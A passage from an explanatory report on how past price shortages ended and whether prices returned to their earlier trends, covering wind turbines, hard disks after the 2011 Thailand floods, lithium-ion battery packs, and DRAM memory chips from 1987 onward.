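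With a later starting date, more of the price increase seems to come from the seller's market rather than from larger turbines, because turbines grew fastest in the first years after 2002. Starting in 2004 leaves out about 40% of the growth in rotor diameter between 2002 and 2008, and starting in 2005 leaves out more than 80%.

### Did wind costs recover?

The price per kilowatt slowly returned to its old level. In 2023 dollars, turbines cost about $1,000 per kilowatt in 2000–2002 and more than $2,000 in 2008. By 2020, the price had fallen by more than half, according to Wiser and colleagues. The levelised cost returned to its earlier level sooner. It fell from about $100 in 2011 to $41 in 2018, and if it fell at a steady rate, it passed its 2005 level of $73 in about 2013.

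The levelised cost fell by about 12% a year between 2011 and 2018, faster than the rate of about 5% a year before 2005.

The cost of electricity from wind came much closer to its earlier downward trend than the cost of building wind projects did. World wind capacity doubled about five times between 2002 and 2023, so at a learning rate of 14.4%, the cost of a project per kilowatt should have fallen by 54%. Instead, projects cost about $1,700 per kilowatt from 2018 on, roughly as much as in the early 2000s. For electricity, extending the 1999–2005 decline gives about $37 per megawatt-hour for 2018, about a tenth below the actual $41. That projection relies on two data points, so the agreement could be partly luck.

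The difference comes from the rotor again. New turbines in 2023 had about 4.2 square metres of rotor per kilowatt, against 2.5 in 2002. Turbines were priced at $1,000 per kilowatt in both periods, so the price per square metre of rotor fell 40%, from about $400 to $240. The price per kilowatt does not show this fall.

Since 2018, wind power costs have moved above their earlier trend, both per kilowatt of capacity and per megawatt-hour of electricity. Supply problems and higher commodity prices raised turbine prices between 2020 and 2022. Prices eased slightly in 2023 and averaged $1,070 per kilowatt in 2024, according to Wiser, Millstein and colleagues (2025), in *Land-Based Wind Energy Technology Data Update*. The levelised cost reached $49 per megawatt-hour in 2023, against about $28 on the extended trend. Higher interest rates and lower capacity factors contributed to that rise, along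 with turbine prices.

Later reports are mixed. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put turbine prices 22% above their early 2022 level. Tariffs kept turbine costs high in the United States, according to Wood Mackenzie and the American Clean Power Association's *US wind energy monitor* (2025). In Europe, lower prices in government tenders have begun to bring turbine costs down, the first reductions of the decade according to Bond-Smith (2026).

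## Did hard disk prices recover after the 2011 Thailand floods?

Hard disk prices rose in late 2011 because floods in Thailand put factories under water, whereas polysilicon prices had risen because demand outgrew the factories. Disk production recovered within about a year, and after two years a gigabyte of disk storage cost no more than before the floods. But its price never again fell as fast as it had before, mainly because drive capacity began to grow more slowly, which repairing the factories could not change.

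### How much production the floods stopped

*Farming Hard Drives*, an account by the American online backup company Backblaze, reports that by mid-October 2011 the floods had damaged factories that helped make nearly half of the world's hard disks. At Western Digital's plant in Bang Pa-In, the water reached 1.8 metres and stayed for more than a month. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand's Flood* describes how Thai navy divers salvaged the production tools. The floods also hurt Western Digital's main rival, Seagate, by disrupting its component suppliers.

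Early estimates put the loss at up to half of world capacity, while CDRinfo's *HDD Prices Remain High Despite Industry Recovery From Flood* (2012) puts it at a quarter. Shipments fell by 29% in the fourth quarter, which is closer to the lower figure. The next table combines shipments and average prices from the research firm IHS iSuppli, as reported in CDRinfo's *Hard Disk Drive Prices Not Expected to Return to Pre-Flood Levels* (2012). The shipments for late 2011 are calculated from the 29% fall.

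| Quarter | Drives shipped (millions) | Average price per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2011 | 173 | $51 |
| Q4 2011 | about 123 | $66 |
| Q1 2012 | 145 | $66 |
| Q2 2012 (forecast) | 159 | $65 |
| Q3 2012 (forecast) | 176 | – |

By the end of May 2012, about seven months after the floods, manufacturing capacity was at or near its old level, but prices had barely fallen. IHS expected makers to ship 92% as many drives in the second quarter as before the floods, at a price 27% higher.

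### Why shop prices rose so much more than the average

Before the floods, a 2-terabyte Western Digital drive cost $70 in shops. Less than a month later it cost $245, and by December it had fallen to $163. The average price of all drives rose by only 28%.

Part of the difference comes from choosing a single model at its peak price. Iyer's *HDDs Return to Pre-Flood Prices* reports that average retail prices, weighted by each drive's popularity, rose 73%, from 5.5 to 9.5 cents per gigabyte.

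The rest arose because computer makers such as HP, Apple and Dell bought drives straight from the manufacturers, while shops sold what remained. In the second quarter of 2012, more computer makers signed long-term agreements that guaranteed deliveries at about 20% above the pre-flood price. If nine in ten drives had sold at that premium, the remaining tenth would have had to sell at about twice its pre-flood price to produce the reported average. As with polysilicon, the most visible price applied to a small part of the market.

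### What the shortage cost Backblaze

Backblaze needed more than 50 terabytes of new drives a day and had no long-term supply agreement. Its buyer had been paying $129 for a 3-terabyte drive, but two weeks later the same shop was charging $349.

External drives, which come in a case, had gone up much less in price. Costco and Best Buy sold 3-terabyte models for $169, at least $100 less than a bare drive. Backblaze's employees therefore bought external drives from shops around the San Francisco Bay Area and removed the cases. In mid-November, shops began to limit customers to two drives each, and Costco banned two of the employees from buying more. The company then asked friends and relatives across the country to buy drives and post them to California. By mid-February 2012 it had collected 5.5 petabytes this way, or about 1,800 drives.

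In a review two years after the floods, Backblaze calculated that it had spent $2.31 million on drives from October 2011 to September 2013. Had prices kept falling at their earlier rate, it would have spent $1.78 million. Had it gone on buying the same drives from the same manufacturer, the bill would have been $2.92 million. The shortage therefore cost Backblaze about $530,000, or 30% more than it would otherwise have paid, and the improvised purchases saved it about $610,000. (These savings leave out whatever the employees' time was worth.)

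### Was the forecast of 2014 right?

When the shortage began, industry analysts expected it to last between three months and a year. By June 2012, IHS forecast that average prices would not return to their pre-flood level until 2014. *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* (Eddy, 2012) reports IHS's reasoning that even if computer makers stopped signing expensive long-term agreements by the end of 2012, prices would need to fall 6% a quarter for about four quarters to return to that level. They had not fallen that fast in any two consecutive quarters in the previous three years.

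Backblaze paid 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and did not pay that little again until September 2013. Iyer's retail averages had also returned to their old level by about then, since he wrote of helium-filled drives as a future product and manufacturers introduced them in 2013. Prices per gigabyte therefore seem to have recovered a few months sooner than IHS had forecast for prices per drive. The price of a drive can stay high while the price per gigabyte falls, because newer drives hold more. At 4.4 cents per gigabyte, the 4-terabyte drives that Backblaze was buying in 2013 cost about $176 each, whereas its 3-terabyte drives had cost $130 before the floods. IHS may well have been right about drive prices.

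### The level returned, but the rate did not

Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* extends the company's purchase records to November 2022. The prices are those paid by a single bulk buyer and are not adjusted for inflation. They fell 30% a year between January 2009 and September 2011, and the table compares later prices with what they would have been if that rate had continued.

| Date | Main drive size | Price per gigabyte | Projected price | Actual / projected |
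|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 1 TB | 11.4 cents | – | – |
| September 2011 | 3 TB | 4.4 cents | 4.4 cents | 1 |
| September 2013 | 4 TB | 4.4 cents | 2.2 cents | 2 |
| Mid-2017 | 8 TB | about 3.3 cents | 0.55 cents | 6 |
| November 2022 | 16 TB | 1.44 cents | 0.08 cents | 18 |

After September 2013 the price fell by between 11 and 12% a year. Even in a better stretch, from January 2015 to January 2017, it fell by 26%, according to Klein (2017), in *HDD Cost/GB Calculated on 75,000 Drives*. That is 14% a year, about half the earlier rate. (Backblaze itself quotes an average fall of about 0.5% a month since 2009. It divides the total percentage by the number of months, and the compound rate is 1.2%.)

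Hard disk prices returned to their pre-flood level, but not to their earlier rate of decline or their projected path. The two-year pause explains only a small part of the gap between actual and projected prices in 2022. The pause left the price at twice the projection, and the slower decline after 2013 multiplied the gap by almost nine.

Those numbers depend on a starting rate measured over less than three years. Backblaze's estimate of what it would have spent without the floods implies that prices would have fallen more gradually, by roughly 20% a year. The actual 2022 price was about four times what that rate would have produced. The pause contributed a factor of about 1.6 and the slower decline afterward about 2.5, so the slower decline still accounts for more of the gap.

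### Floods, mergers or slower technical progress?

The floods are a poor explanation for the slower fall in prices after 2013. Manufacturers had already replaced the lost capacity, and it is hard to see how a flooded plant in 2011 would still be slowing the fall in 2020.

Mergers are a more plausible explanation. Just after the floods, Seagate took over Samsung's disk business and Western Digital took over Hitachi's, leaving Toshiba as the only other manufacturer. Seagate and Western Digital's combined market share rose from 62% to 85%. An IHS analyst said at the time that the two companies could now control prices, and Western Digital's accounts fit that view. Its *Form 10-Q* shows that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 20% in the last quarter before the floods. In the first quarter of 2013, long after production had recovered, the margin was still 28%,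 although the later accounts include Hitachi's business and are not fully comparable.

If production cost stays the same, raising the margin from 20% to 28% raises the price by about 11%. Western Digital's margin in the 2025 fiscal year was 38.8%, which would make the price about 31% higher than at the 2011 margin. Neither increase is nearly enough to explain a price that was four or eighteen times the projection, so most of the slowdown must have come from a slower fall in the cost of making a gigabyte.

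In Backblaze's records, slower growth in drive capacity accounts for almost all of the slower fall in the price per gigabyte after 2011. The size of the drives it bought grew by about 50% a year from 2009 to 2011, but by only 16% a year from 2011 to 2022. The price of one drive rose by about 5% a year in both periods, from $114 to $130 and then to $230.

Manufacturers can make a drive hold more by storing more data per square centimetre on its platters, the spinning disks inside, or by fitting more platters, but both had become harder. Every drive Backblaze bought up to 2022 used the same basic method, perpendicular magnetic recording. Iyer expected no further price falls soon without something new, such as filling drives with helium, which causes less turbulence than air and so allows more and thinner platters. A newer recording method briefly heats the platter so that it can hold smaller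 bits, which lets Seagate's largest drives in 2026 store 44 terabytes.

This slowdown may have begun before the floods, but that is less certain. The price of a gigabyte fell from over $1 million in 1981 to less than 5 cents in 2011, an average of about 43% a year. Backblaze recorded a slower fall of 30% a year just before the floods. But the two figures come from different kinds of purchases, and Backblaze's covers less than three years, so it could differ from the long-term average by chance.

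The mergers may also have contributed to the technical slowdown. Seagate and Western Digital had to absorb large acquisitions just when they needed new recording methods, which Backblaze suggested in 2013 as a possible cause. They also faced fewer competitors if those methods came late. In 2022, Backblaze concluded that nobody can say what a gigabyte would have cost without the mergers. Margins can't settle the question, because we can't tell from them which improvements a more competitive industry would have made.

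This was difficult to see during the shortage. In 2012 and 2013, analysts had good reason to blame the floods for high prices, and a slower underlying decline in prices would have looked like a slow recovery from the floods.

### Disk prices in 2026

In 2022 Backblaze predicted that hard disks would cost 1 cent per gigabyte by mid-2025. Instead, contract prices began to rise in 2025. TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that by June 2026 they had risen for five quarters in a row because manufacturers were prioritising data centres. DIGITIMES's *HDD供應吃緊加劇 2Q26大宗貿易價季增10%、雲端巨頭也缺貨* (2026) reports that they rose by about 10% in the second quarter of 2026 and that distributors could hardly find drives of 1 or 2 terabytes.

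Shop prices rose even faster. Futurism's *AI Data Centers Are Now Spiking Hard Drive Prices* gives an average increase of 46% between September and January. Shanklin (2026) reports in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* that prices had doubled by September 2026.

*Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled* (Loynds, 2026) also attributes the price rise to a threat to the helium supply. Qatar supplies a third of the world's helium, and Iranian missiles hit its industrial city of Ras Laffan in March 2026. But only high-capacity drives contain helium, and much of the price rise came before March, so demand from data centres better explains most of it.

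Seagate's results allow only a rough comparison with the earlier series, because its revenue covers all its products and customers. *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Seagate had revenue of $4.23 billion and shipped 220 exabytes of storage in the quarter to 2 October 2026. That is about 1.9 cents per gigabyte, a third more than Backblaze paid in 2022 and roughly twice what the price would have been if it had kept falling at its post-2013 rate.

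The present shortage also differs from the one in 2011 because manufacturers have sold their output far in advance, rather than lost a large part of their factories. Western Digital's chief executive said early in 2026 that the company was "pretty much sold out for calendar 2026", and Seagate has since committed most of its high-capacity supply until 2028.

Seagate plans to put more data on each drive rather than make more drives, and expects this to raise the capacity it ships to data centres by about 25% a year. A Seagate executive said in Tom's Hardware's *Seagate CCO says storage price hikes are 'the new normal'* that demand for storage is growing by a percentage in the mid-20s. If both figures hold, Seagate's supply will only keep pace with demand, and relief will have to come from elsewhere. Western Digital is investing more and Toshiba plans to expand. Some buyers are switching to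 flash drives, according to the flash maker Kioxia in Blocks and Files' *Now Kioxia coins gold from NAND shortage, with more coming* (2026), but flash memory is also scarce.

Seagate's cost per terabyte is still falling, but by a mid-single-digit percentage instead of the earlier 15%, because the components it buys have become more expensive. *希捷科技发布2027财年第一财季财务业绩* (杨, 2026) reports that the company's gross margin rose from 39.4% to 57.3% in a year. If costs were unchanged, that increase in margin would raise the price by 42%.

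## Why did battery packs get dearer in 2022, and for how long?

Lithium-ion battery packs became more expensive in 2022 for the first time since BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, began its yearly price survey in 2010. The main cause was lithium, whose price in China had risen more than tenfold in two years. Within a year, packs were cheaper than before the shortage, and by 2024 their price had almost returned to the path BloombergNEF had forecast in 2020. Pack prices rose again in 2026, and lithium was only one of several causes.

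### What the survey measures

BloombergNEF's *Increase in Battery Prices Could Affect EV Progress* (2022) draws on almost 200 prices collected for that year from buyers and sellers of batteries for cars, commercial vehicles, buses and stationary storage. Its headline figure is the average price per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of capacity, weighted by volume, so it can change when buyers choose different batteries, even if no battery changes in price.

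Each new survey also adjusts earlier prices for inflation. The 2021 price was $131 in 2021 dollars but $141 in 2022 dollars, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time* (2022). The 2022 price was $151, so packs rose 7% after adjusting for inflation and about 15% without the adjustment. The next survey restated the 2022 price as $161, according to DieselNet's *Bloomberg* (2023).

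The table combines the surveys with BloombergNEF's year-ahead forecasts. The 2022 forecast comes from Energy-Storage.News' *BloombergNEF*, and the 2026 forecast comes from electrive's *Bloomberg study claims battery prices will continue to fall at slower rate* (2025). The prices for 2023 to 2025 are in Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025), and those marked "about" are calculated from the real price changes.

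| Year | Price in that year's survey ($/kWh) | Same price in the next survey | Real change | Forecast a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 131 | 141 | −6% | – |
| 2022 | 151 | 161 | +7% | 135 |
| 2023 | 139 | about 144 | −14% | 152 |
| 2024 | 115 | about 117 | −20% | – |
| 2025 | 108 | 111 | −8% | – |
| 2026 | 117 | – | +5% | 105 |

### Why lithium ran short

In October 2020 a tonne of lithium carbonate, the form in which many battery makers buy lithium, cost about 45,000 yuan in China. A year later it cost 185,000 yuan, or $28,675, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Lithium ion battery prices rise for first time in gigafactory era* (2021). The price peaked in November 2022 at nearly 600,000 yuan, a little over $80,000, and fell by roughly four fifths over the following year. In the first ten months of 2025 it averaged $9,202, according to Diario Huarpe's *El precio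 del litio se desplomó un 20,2% en octubre* (2026).

Lithium prices fell steadily between 2018 and 2020, so mining companies postponed new projects and idled some mines. Electric car sales then grew much faster than those companies had planned for. Battery demand almost doubled in 2022, to 603 gigawatt-hours, and BloombergNEF blamed the shortage on this surge and on the time needed to bring new supply online. The lithium shortage, like the polysilicon shortage, therefore came from demand outgrowing supply, whereas the hard disk shortage came from lost capacity.

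### How much of the lithium price reached the packs

A battery's chemistry sets the minimum amount of lithium it needs. In a lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cell, each lithium ion that moves between the electrodes carries one unit of charge at about 3.2 volts. Storing a kilowatt-hour therefore takes at least 81 grams of lithium, the amount in 0.43 kilograms of lithium carbonate. Real cells need more, because some of the lithium never moves and some gets trapped during the first charge. The next table assumes 0.6 kilograms of lithium carbonate per kilowatt-hour. Its prices come from different markets, so they are only roughly comparable.

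| Period | Lithium carbonate ($/t) | Cost per kWh of battery |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | about 6,900 | $4 |
| October 2021 | 28,675 | $17 |
| November 2022 (peak) | about 80,000 | $48 |
| January–October 2025 (average) | 9,202 | $6 |
| January–October 2026 (average) | 19,570 | $12 |

Lithium's share of the price of a battery pack rose from about 3% in 2020 to almost a third when lithium prices peaked in November 2022. The increase in lithium prices from October 2021 to that peak should have added $31 per kWh to the price of a pack, and nickel and cobalt had become more expensive too. Yet the average pack price rose by only $10 per kWh from 2021 to 2022. This comparison is inexact because the $31 is based on lithium prices in two single months, but both were above the average for their year, so the errors partly cancel.

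Much of the gap disappears if the 2022 price is compared with what packs would have cost without the shortage. In 2020 BloombergNEF forecast that packs would fall from $137 to $101 by 2023, or about 10% a year. At that rate, the $141 pack of 2021 would have cost about $127 in 2022. The shortage therefore made packs about $24 more expensive, three quarters of what lithium should have added.

The product mix explains some of the rest. LFP batteries contain no nickel or cobalt and cost about 20% less than the main nickel-based type, and BloombergNEF expected them to power around 40% of the electric vehicles sold in 2022. If their share had grown from 25% to 40% that year, the average price at the old mix would have been about $156 instead of $151. This $5 partly overlaps with the normal yearly fall, since battery prices fall partly because manufacturers switch to cheaper chemistries.

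LFP cells themselves rose in price by 27%, according to Energy-Storage.News. On the same assumptions about price and market share, an average of $151 implies that an LFP pack cost about $131, or $28 more than in 2021, which is close to the whole $31. Nickel-based packs must then have risen by only about $10, although they contain a similar amount of lithium, so something delayed or absorbed their extra cost.

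Contracts are one likely reason pack prices rose later than lithium prices. Between October 2020 and October 2021, the cost of the lithium in a kilowatt-hour of battery capacity rose by $13, but packs still fell 6% in price in 2021. Several large Chinese battery makers wrote to their customers about new price terms only that autumn, in some cases replacing fixed prices. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence expected smaller manufacturers to raise prices first and the leading ones last. So a carmaker with an older contract could pay well below the current cost of materials for months. Battery makers also accepted lower margins in 2022.

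The evidence is less clear on whether the other parts of a pack became cheaper. Energy-Storage.News reported in 2022 that cells' share of the cost of an electric car's pack had risen from 74% to 83% within a year. Applied to the average pack, these shares mean that the cost of cells rose by $21 while the cost of the casing, electronics and assembly fell by $11. But in 2021 the same outlet had put that year's share at 82%, which would mean that those other costs barely changed.

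### The forecast that missed the turn

In December 2022, BloombergNEF expected packs to cost $152 in 2023, slightly more than in 2022 after inflation, and to get cheaper from 2024 as new lithium mines opened. But pack prices fell by 14% in 2023. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Hit Record Low of $139/kWh* (2023) attributes the fall to cheaper materials and components, since capacity had grown at every stage of production while demand grew less than some in the industry expected. Prices fell even though demand was on track to grow by 53% that year.

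An annual average can also hide a fall in prices that has already begun. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Global cell prices fall below $100/kWh for first time in two years* uses a separate series, in which the price of cells reached $146.40 per kWh in March 2022, eight months before lithium peaked. By 2023 it had fallen by a third, to $98.20. Nickel and cobalt had been getting cheaper for months when BloombergNEF made its forecast.

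In 2021 BloombergNEF forecast a price of $135 for 2022, below the actual price of about $140 in 2021 dollars. It underestimated the shortage while lithium prices were rising and then overestimated how long the shortage would last.

### When pack prices recovered

Battery pack prices returned to their old level in 2023. Adjusted to 2023 dollars, packs cost about $150 in 2021 and $139 in 2023. Without adjusting for inflation, they did not become cheaper than in 2021 until 2024.

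The rate of decline also recovered, though how fully depends on the comparison. Pack prices fell by 14% a year between 2022 and 2025, but prices in 2022 were unusually high. From 2021 to 2025 they fell by 9% a year, almost exactly as BloombergNEF had forecast in 2020. That was only about half the average rate of 18% a year between 2010 and 2021, which includes early years when the industry was small and production could double quickly.

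For the third test, the next table extends the 2020 forecast at the same yearly rate and applies the survey's real changes to the 2020 price.

| Year | Forecast path (2020 $/kWh) | Actual price (2020 $/kWh) | Actual / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 137 | 137 | 1.00 |
| 2021 | 124 | 129 | 1.04 |
| 2022 | 112 | 138 | 1.23 |
| 2023 | 101 | 119 | 1.17 |
| 2024 | 91 | 95 | 1.04 |
| 2025 | 82 | 87 | 1.06 |
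| 2026 | 74 | 92 | 1.23 |

By 2024, two years after its peak, the price was within 4% of its forecast path. It stayed far above the older trend of 18% annual declines, and was still about 50% above it in 2025. The forecast better reflects what people expected just before the shortage, but it is one firm's judgement rather than a fitted curve.

Prices fell again partly because of excess capacity. China made an estimated 557 gigawatt-hours of cells for stationary storage in 2025, more than twice what the world installed, and the price of storage packs fell by 45% that year. McKerracher (2025) argued in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* that manufacturers' margins had dipped only slightly, so the lower profits to which analysts often attribute such price falls did not fully account for this one.

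Battery metals became more expensive again in 2025, but packs did not. Cobalt rose by 124% between January and October after the Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted exports. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the lack of a rise in pack prices to wider use of LFP, long-term contracts and hedging. Lithium's low price is a simpler partial explanation. At $9,202 a tonne, even a 30% rise adds less than $2 per kWh, so 2025 was a weak test of whether higher metal prices raise pack prices. McKerracher warned that sustained high metal prices would eventually do so.

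### The second increase, in 2026

Lithium carbonate averaged $19,570 a tonne in the first ten months of 2026, more than double the average a year earlier. China's most traded futures contract for it reached 209,840 yuan a tonne in mid-May. An analyst quoted in Yicai's *碳酸锂价格触及年内低点 较5月中旬高点已跌去近六成* (2026) attributes the high prices to disruption at mines in Zimbabwe, manufacturers stocking up to export early, and demand for energy storage.

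Pack prices rose by 5% in 2026, to $117 per kWh, instead of falling to $105 as BloombergNEF had forecast. The extra cost of lithium, about $6 per kWh, happens to equal the average rise, but price changes varied too much by product and region for lithium to be the whole explanation. According to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026), prices rose by $17 per kWh for storage batteries and by $2 for electric car packs, although both need similar amounts of lithium. North American prices rose by 16%, while European prices fell by 4%.

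Tariffs and more local production made batteries more expensive in North America. In China, the government reduced tax rebates on battery exports and introduced a consumption tax. Storage demand there also exceeded expectations, leaving some LFP cells in short supply. This let manufacturers raise prices that a year of overproduction had pushed very low. Even after the increase, storage batteries were the cheapest type in the survey.

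A second tightening therefore began in late 2025, but for lithium it had largely reversed a year later. By 4 November 2026 the futures price had fallen to 86,360 yuan, almost 60% below its peak. On 3 December it was $13,263, still 44% above the 2025 average, according to Vedomosti's *Цены на литий упали более чем вдвое с мая* (2026). Idled mines in Australia had begun to reopen, and traders expected ample supply in 2027 and 2028.

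Cell prices again lagged lithium prices. In September, four months after lithium peaked, the Chinese manufacturers CATL and EVE Energy were leading a new round of price increases for storage cells (Xiao, 2026, *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes*). By December, though, battery prices had peaked early in the year and were clearly falling, according to BloombergNEF's Evelina Stoikou (Kothari, 2026, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*).

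Forecasters disagree about whether lithium will stay plentiful. *Lithiumpreis* (2026), an article on the German investor site aktiencheck, collects their estimates. In October Goldman Sachs expected a deficit of 404,000 tonnes in 2026 to become a surplus of 444,000 tonnes by 2028, while Benchmark still expected a deficit in 2027. Chinese producers that buy their ore need about 140,000 yuan a tonne to cover their costs, far more than the November price, so some may cut production.

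BloombergNEF expects the average pack price to fall again in 2027. China plans to abolish its remaining export rebate for batteries in January and raise the consumption tax later that year, so Chinese buyers and exporters may see less of that fall.

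## How did earlier memory-chip shortages end?

Memory-chip prices rose for about two years from 1987 and again from mid-2016. After the first rise, prices fell as demand weakened in 1989, although Japanese manufacturers slowed the decline by cutting output. After the second, prices fell by about two thirds within 15 months. Only three large producers remained by then, and many people had expected them to avoid such a collapse.

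### The slump before the first shortage

*Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) traces the political and economic origins of a 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan that many chip buyers later blamed for the shortage. The agreement grew out of a chip glut. American shipments of microcomputers rose fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell 8% in 1985, just after Japanese chip makers had more than doubled their yearly investment. Between early 1984 and mid-1985, the price of a 64K DRAM, which stores 64 kilobits, fell from $3.00 to $0.75. The price of the newer 256K chip fell from $31 to $3, though part of that drop was normal for a new product.

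Mostek went bankrupt, and Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAMs. Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American firms still selling them to other companies. An American government study that Irwin cites attributed three quarters of the lost revenue to weaker demand and only a quarter to lost market share, so imports were not the direct cause.

In December 1985 the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether Japanese firms were dumping 256K and larger chips, meaning selling them below fair value. The US and Japan signed a semiconductor agreement on 2 September 1986, according to the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. The United States suspended the dumping cases, and Japanese firms accepted minimum export prices set separately for each company. The agreement's text, published in The Wire China's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement*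 (2024), also required the firms to report their costs and export prices to MITI, Japan's trade ministry.

The price floors lagged behind costs. Flamm (1993), in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, explains that the Commerce Department set each quarter's floor at the cost projected for the quarter before. The industry's rule of thumb was that costs fell 28% with each doubling of cumulative output. If output doubled in a year, a floor set this way would be about 9% above current cost even if every projection was correct. The first floors were much too high, and by late September the American price of a 256K chip had almost doubled. The next quarter's floors brought the price down again.

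MITI could raise export prices only by getting companies to sell less, and in February 1987 it recommended a 10% cut in output. Many firms evaded its rules until April, when President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Because Japanese firms made 82% of the world's 256K chips and 99% of its 1-megabit chips in 1986, their cuts affected buyers everywhere.

### How much prices rose

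According to Irwin's figures, the price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. A gigabyte would have taken 32,768 of these chips, so its price rose from about $72,000 to $115,000. In *Measurement of DRAM Prices*, Flamm (1993) calls this the first substantial and sustained rise in the recorded history of memory prices.

Buyers without contracts paid far more. Between early 1987 and early 1988, spot retail prices quadrupled while American contract prices rose 60%. About 70% of sales were made through direct contracts between manufacturers and large users. Flamm uses an example in which the spot market accounted for a quarter of all spending before the price increases. In that case, the same purchases would have cost 120% more overall, twice the increase in contract prices.

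By June 1988 computer makers were complaining that the agreement had sharply raised prices and worsened shortages, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* cites Flamm's estimate that higher chip prices added over $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer.

### The agreement or demand?

Defenders of the agreement pointed out that a price floor has no effect while the market price is above it. One of them argued, in remarks published by Tech Monitor, that abandoning the agreement would not produce a single extra chip, and that shortages had also occurred in 1980 and 1984. Flamm's estimates support the first point, because they show American contract prices for 256K chips well above the floors from late 1987 to late 1989.

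But MITI had also restrained output and investment. A new plant took 12 to 18 months to start operating and up to another year to reach mass production. Delaying new plants in 1987 would therefore have reduced supply in 1988 and 1989, even though the Japanese government formally gave up production controls in November 1987. Ending the agreement in mid-1988 would have been too late to help.

Prices inside Japan are the best evidence that the agreement mattered. Large Japanese users paid much less than foreign contract buyers throughout 1988 and into 1989, and Irwin reports that long-term prices in Japan hardly changed. A worldwide rise in demand alone would not create such a gap. But the gap overstates the agreement's effect, because export limits left more chips for Japanese buyers, and manufacturers favoured their long-standing customers in a shortage anyway.

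EPROMs, another type of memory chip, also had price floors, but their prices did not rise comparably. American firms had never left that market, and Japanese firms had a much smaller share of it. Price floors alone were evidently not enough to create a shortage.

Irwin concludes that prices rose mainly because demand from computer makers surged and MITI had induced cutbacks. Flamm adds that manufacturers may simply have misjudged demand, or their own success in raising yields, the share of chips that work. Neither gives a percentage for each cause. Most likely, the computer boom started the shortage and the agreement removed much of the capacity that would have eased it.

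### Who ended the first shortage?

Demand weakened in early 1989, and Japanese manufacturers responded by making fewer chips. In September, Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi each announced cuts of about 10% in 1-megabit chip production. When Flamm asked one executive why he did not lower prices to sell more, he pointed through the window at a rival's headquarters and said his neighbour would lower prices too. Another source described private meetings at which managers from the main companies had printouts of one another's output and capacity.

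Earlier attempts to limit production had failed without government help. In 1981 NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu froze production of 64K chips, but Oki and Mitsubishi soon expanded theirs. Competitors seem to have learned to cooperate under the agreement, and they continued to do so after the official controls ended.

Much of the new competition came from South Korea, where high prices led Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai to enter the market sooner. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Samsung deliberately concentrated on 256K chips when Toshiba and other leaders moved to the next generation, and earned 320 billion won in a single year. Korean firms' share of 256K output rose from 2% in 1986 to 10% in 1989. American firms' share also rose, from 15% to 25%, but none of the companies that had left the market came back. In June 1989, several computer and chip companies planned a joint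 DRAM manufacturer, U.S. Memories, but the plan had collapsed by January 1990 for lack of investors and committed buyers.

During 1990 the American price of 256K chips fell below the floors, although Japanese firms were cutting production sharply. Since the floors had followed costs down, the price was probably also lower than in late 1986. By then chip users had organised their own lobby, which persuaded the US government to drop the antidumping provisions when it renegotiated the agreement in 1991.

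### The second shortage and the long-run price

By 2016 Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made about 95% of the world's DRAM. They had invested cautiously after a weak 2015, and then demand from data centres and smartphones picked up. The contract price of a gigabyte rose from about $3 in mid-2016 to $8.20 in September 2018. Samsung started DRAM production at a new complex in Pyeongtaek in 2018, and SK Hynix opened another plant in Wuxi, China, in 2019. Large cloud companies had meanwhile stopped buying ahead and started using up their stocks. By the end of 2019 a gigabyte cost $2.80.

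The table combines the price of 256K chips with rounded contract prices that market researchers reported for modern memory. The last column compares each low point with the previous one, because comparing prices in a shortage with prices in a slump would exaggerate the change.

| Date | Price per gigabyte | Yearly change since previous low |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1986 (low) | about $72,000 | – |
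| End of 1988 (high) | about $115,000 | – |
| End of 2012 (low) | about $4 | −31% |
| Mid-2016 (low) | about $3 | −8% |
| September 2018 (high) | about $8.20 | – |
| End of 2019 (low) | about $2.80 | −2% |
| September 2021 (high) | about $4.10 | – |
| September 2023 (low) | about $1.30 | −19% |
| Mid-2024 | about $2.10 | – |

The shortage of the late 1980s did not visibly slow the long-term decline in memory prices. Prices fell about 31% a year over the 26 years to 2012, including the two years when they rose. The series has too few early data points to show whether prices also fell back to where the pre-1987 trend would have put them.

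After the second shortage, the price returned to its pre-shortage level in mid-2019, less than a year after the peak. The price had already begun to fall more slowly before 2016, so the shortage cannot have caused the slowdown. Manufacturers were finding it harder to shrink the capacitor that stores each bit, much as disk makers had found it harder to fit more data on a platter.

Whether the price of memory returned to its earlier trend depends on which trend is used. If the price had kept falling at 8% a year, as it did from 2012 to 2016, a gigabyte would have cost about $2.25 at the end of 2019 and $1.65 in September 2023. The actual price was about a quarter higher than that at the end of 2019 and a fifth lower in September 2023, but by mid-2024 it was above the trend again. At the older rate of 31% a year, a gigabyte would have cost about 7 cents in 2023, far less than it did.

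### Do fewer producers mean smaller gluts?

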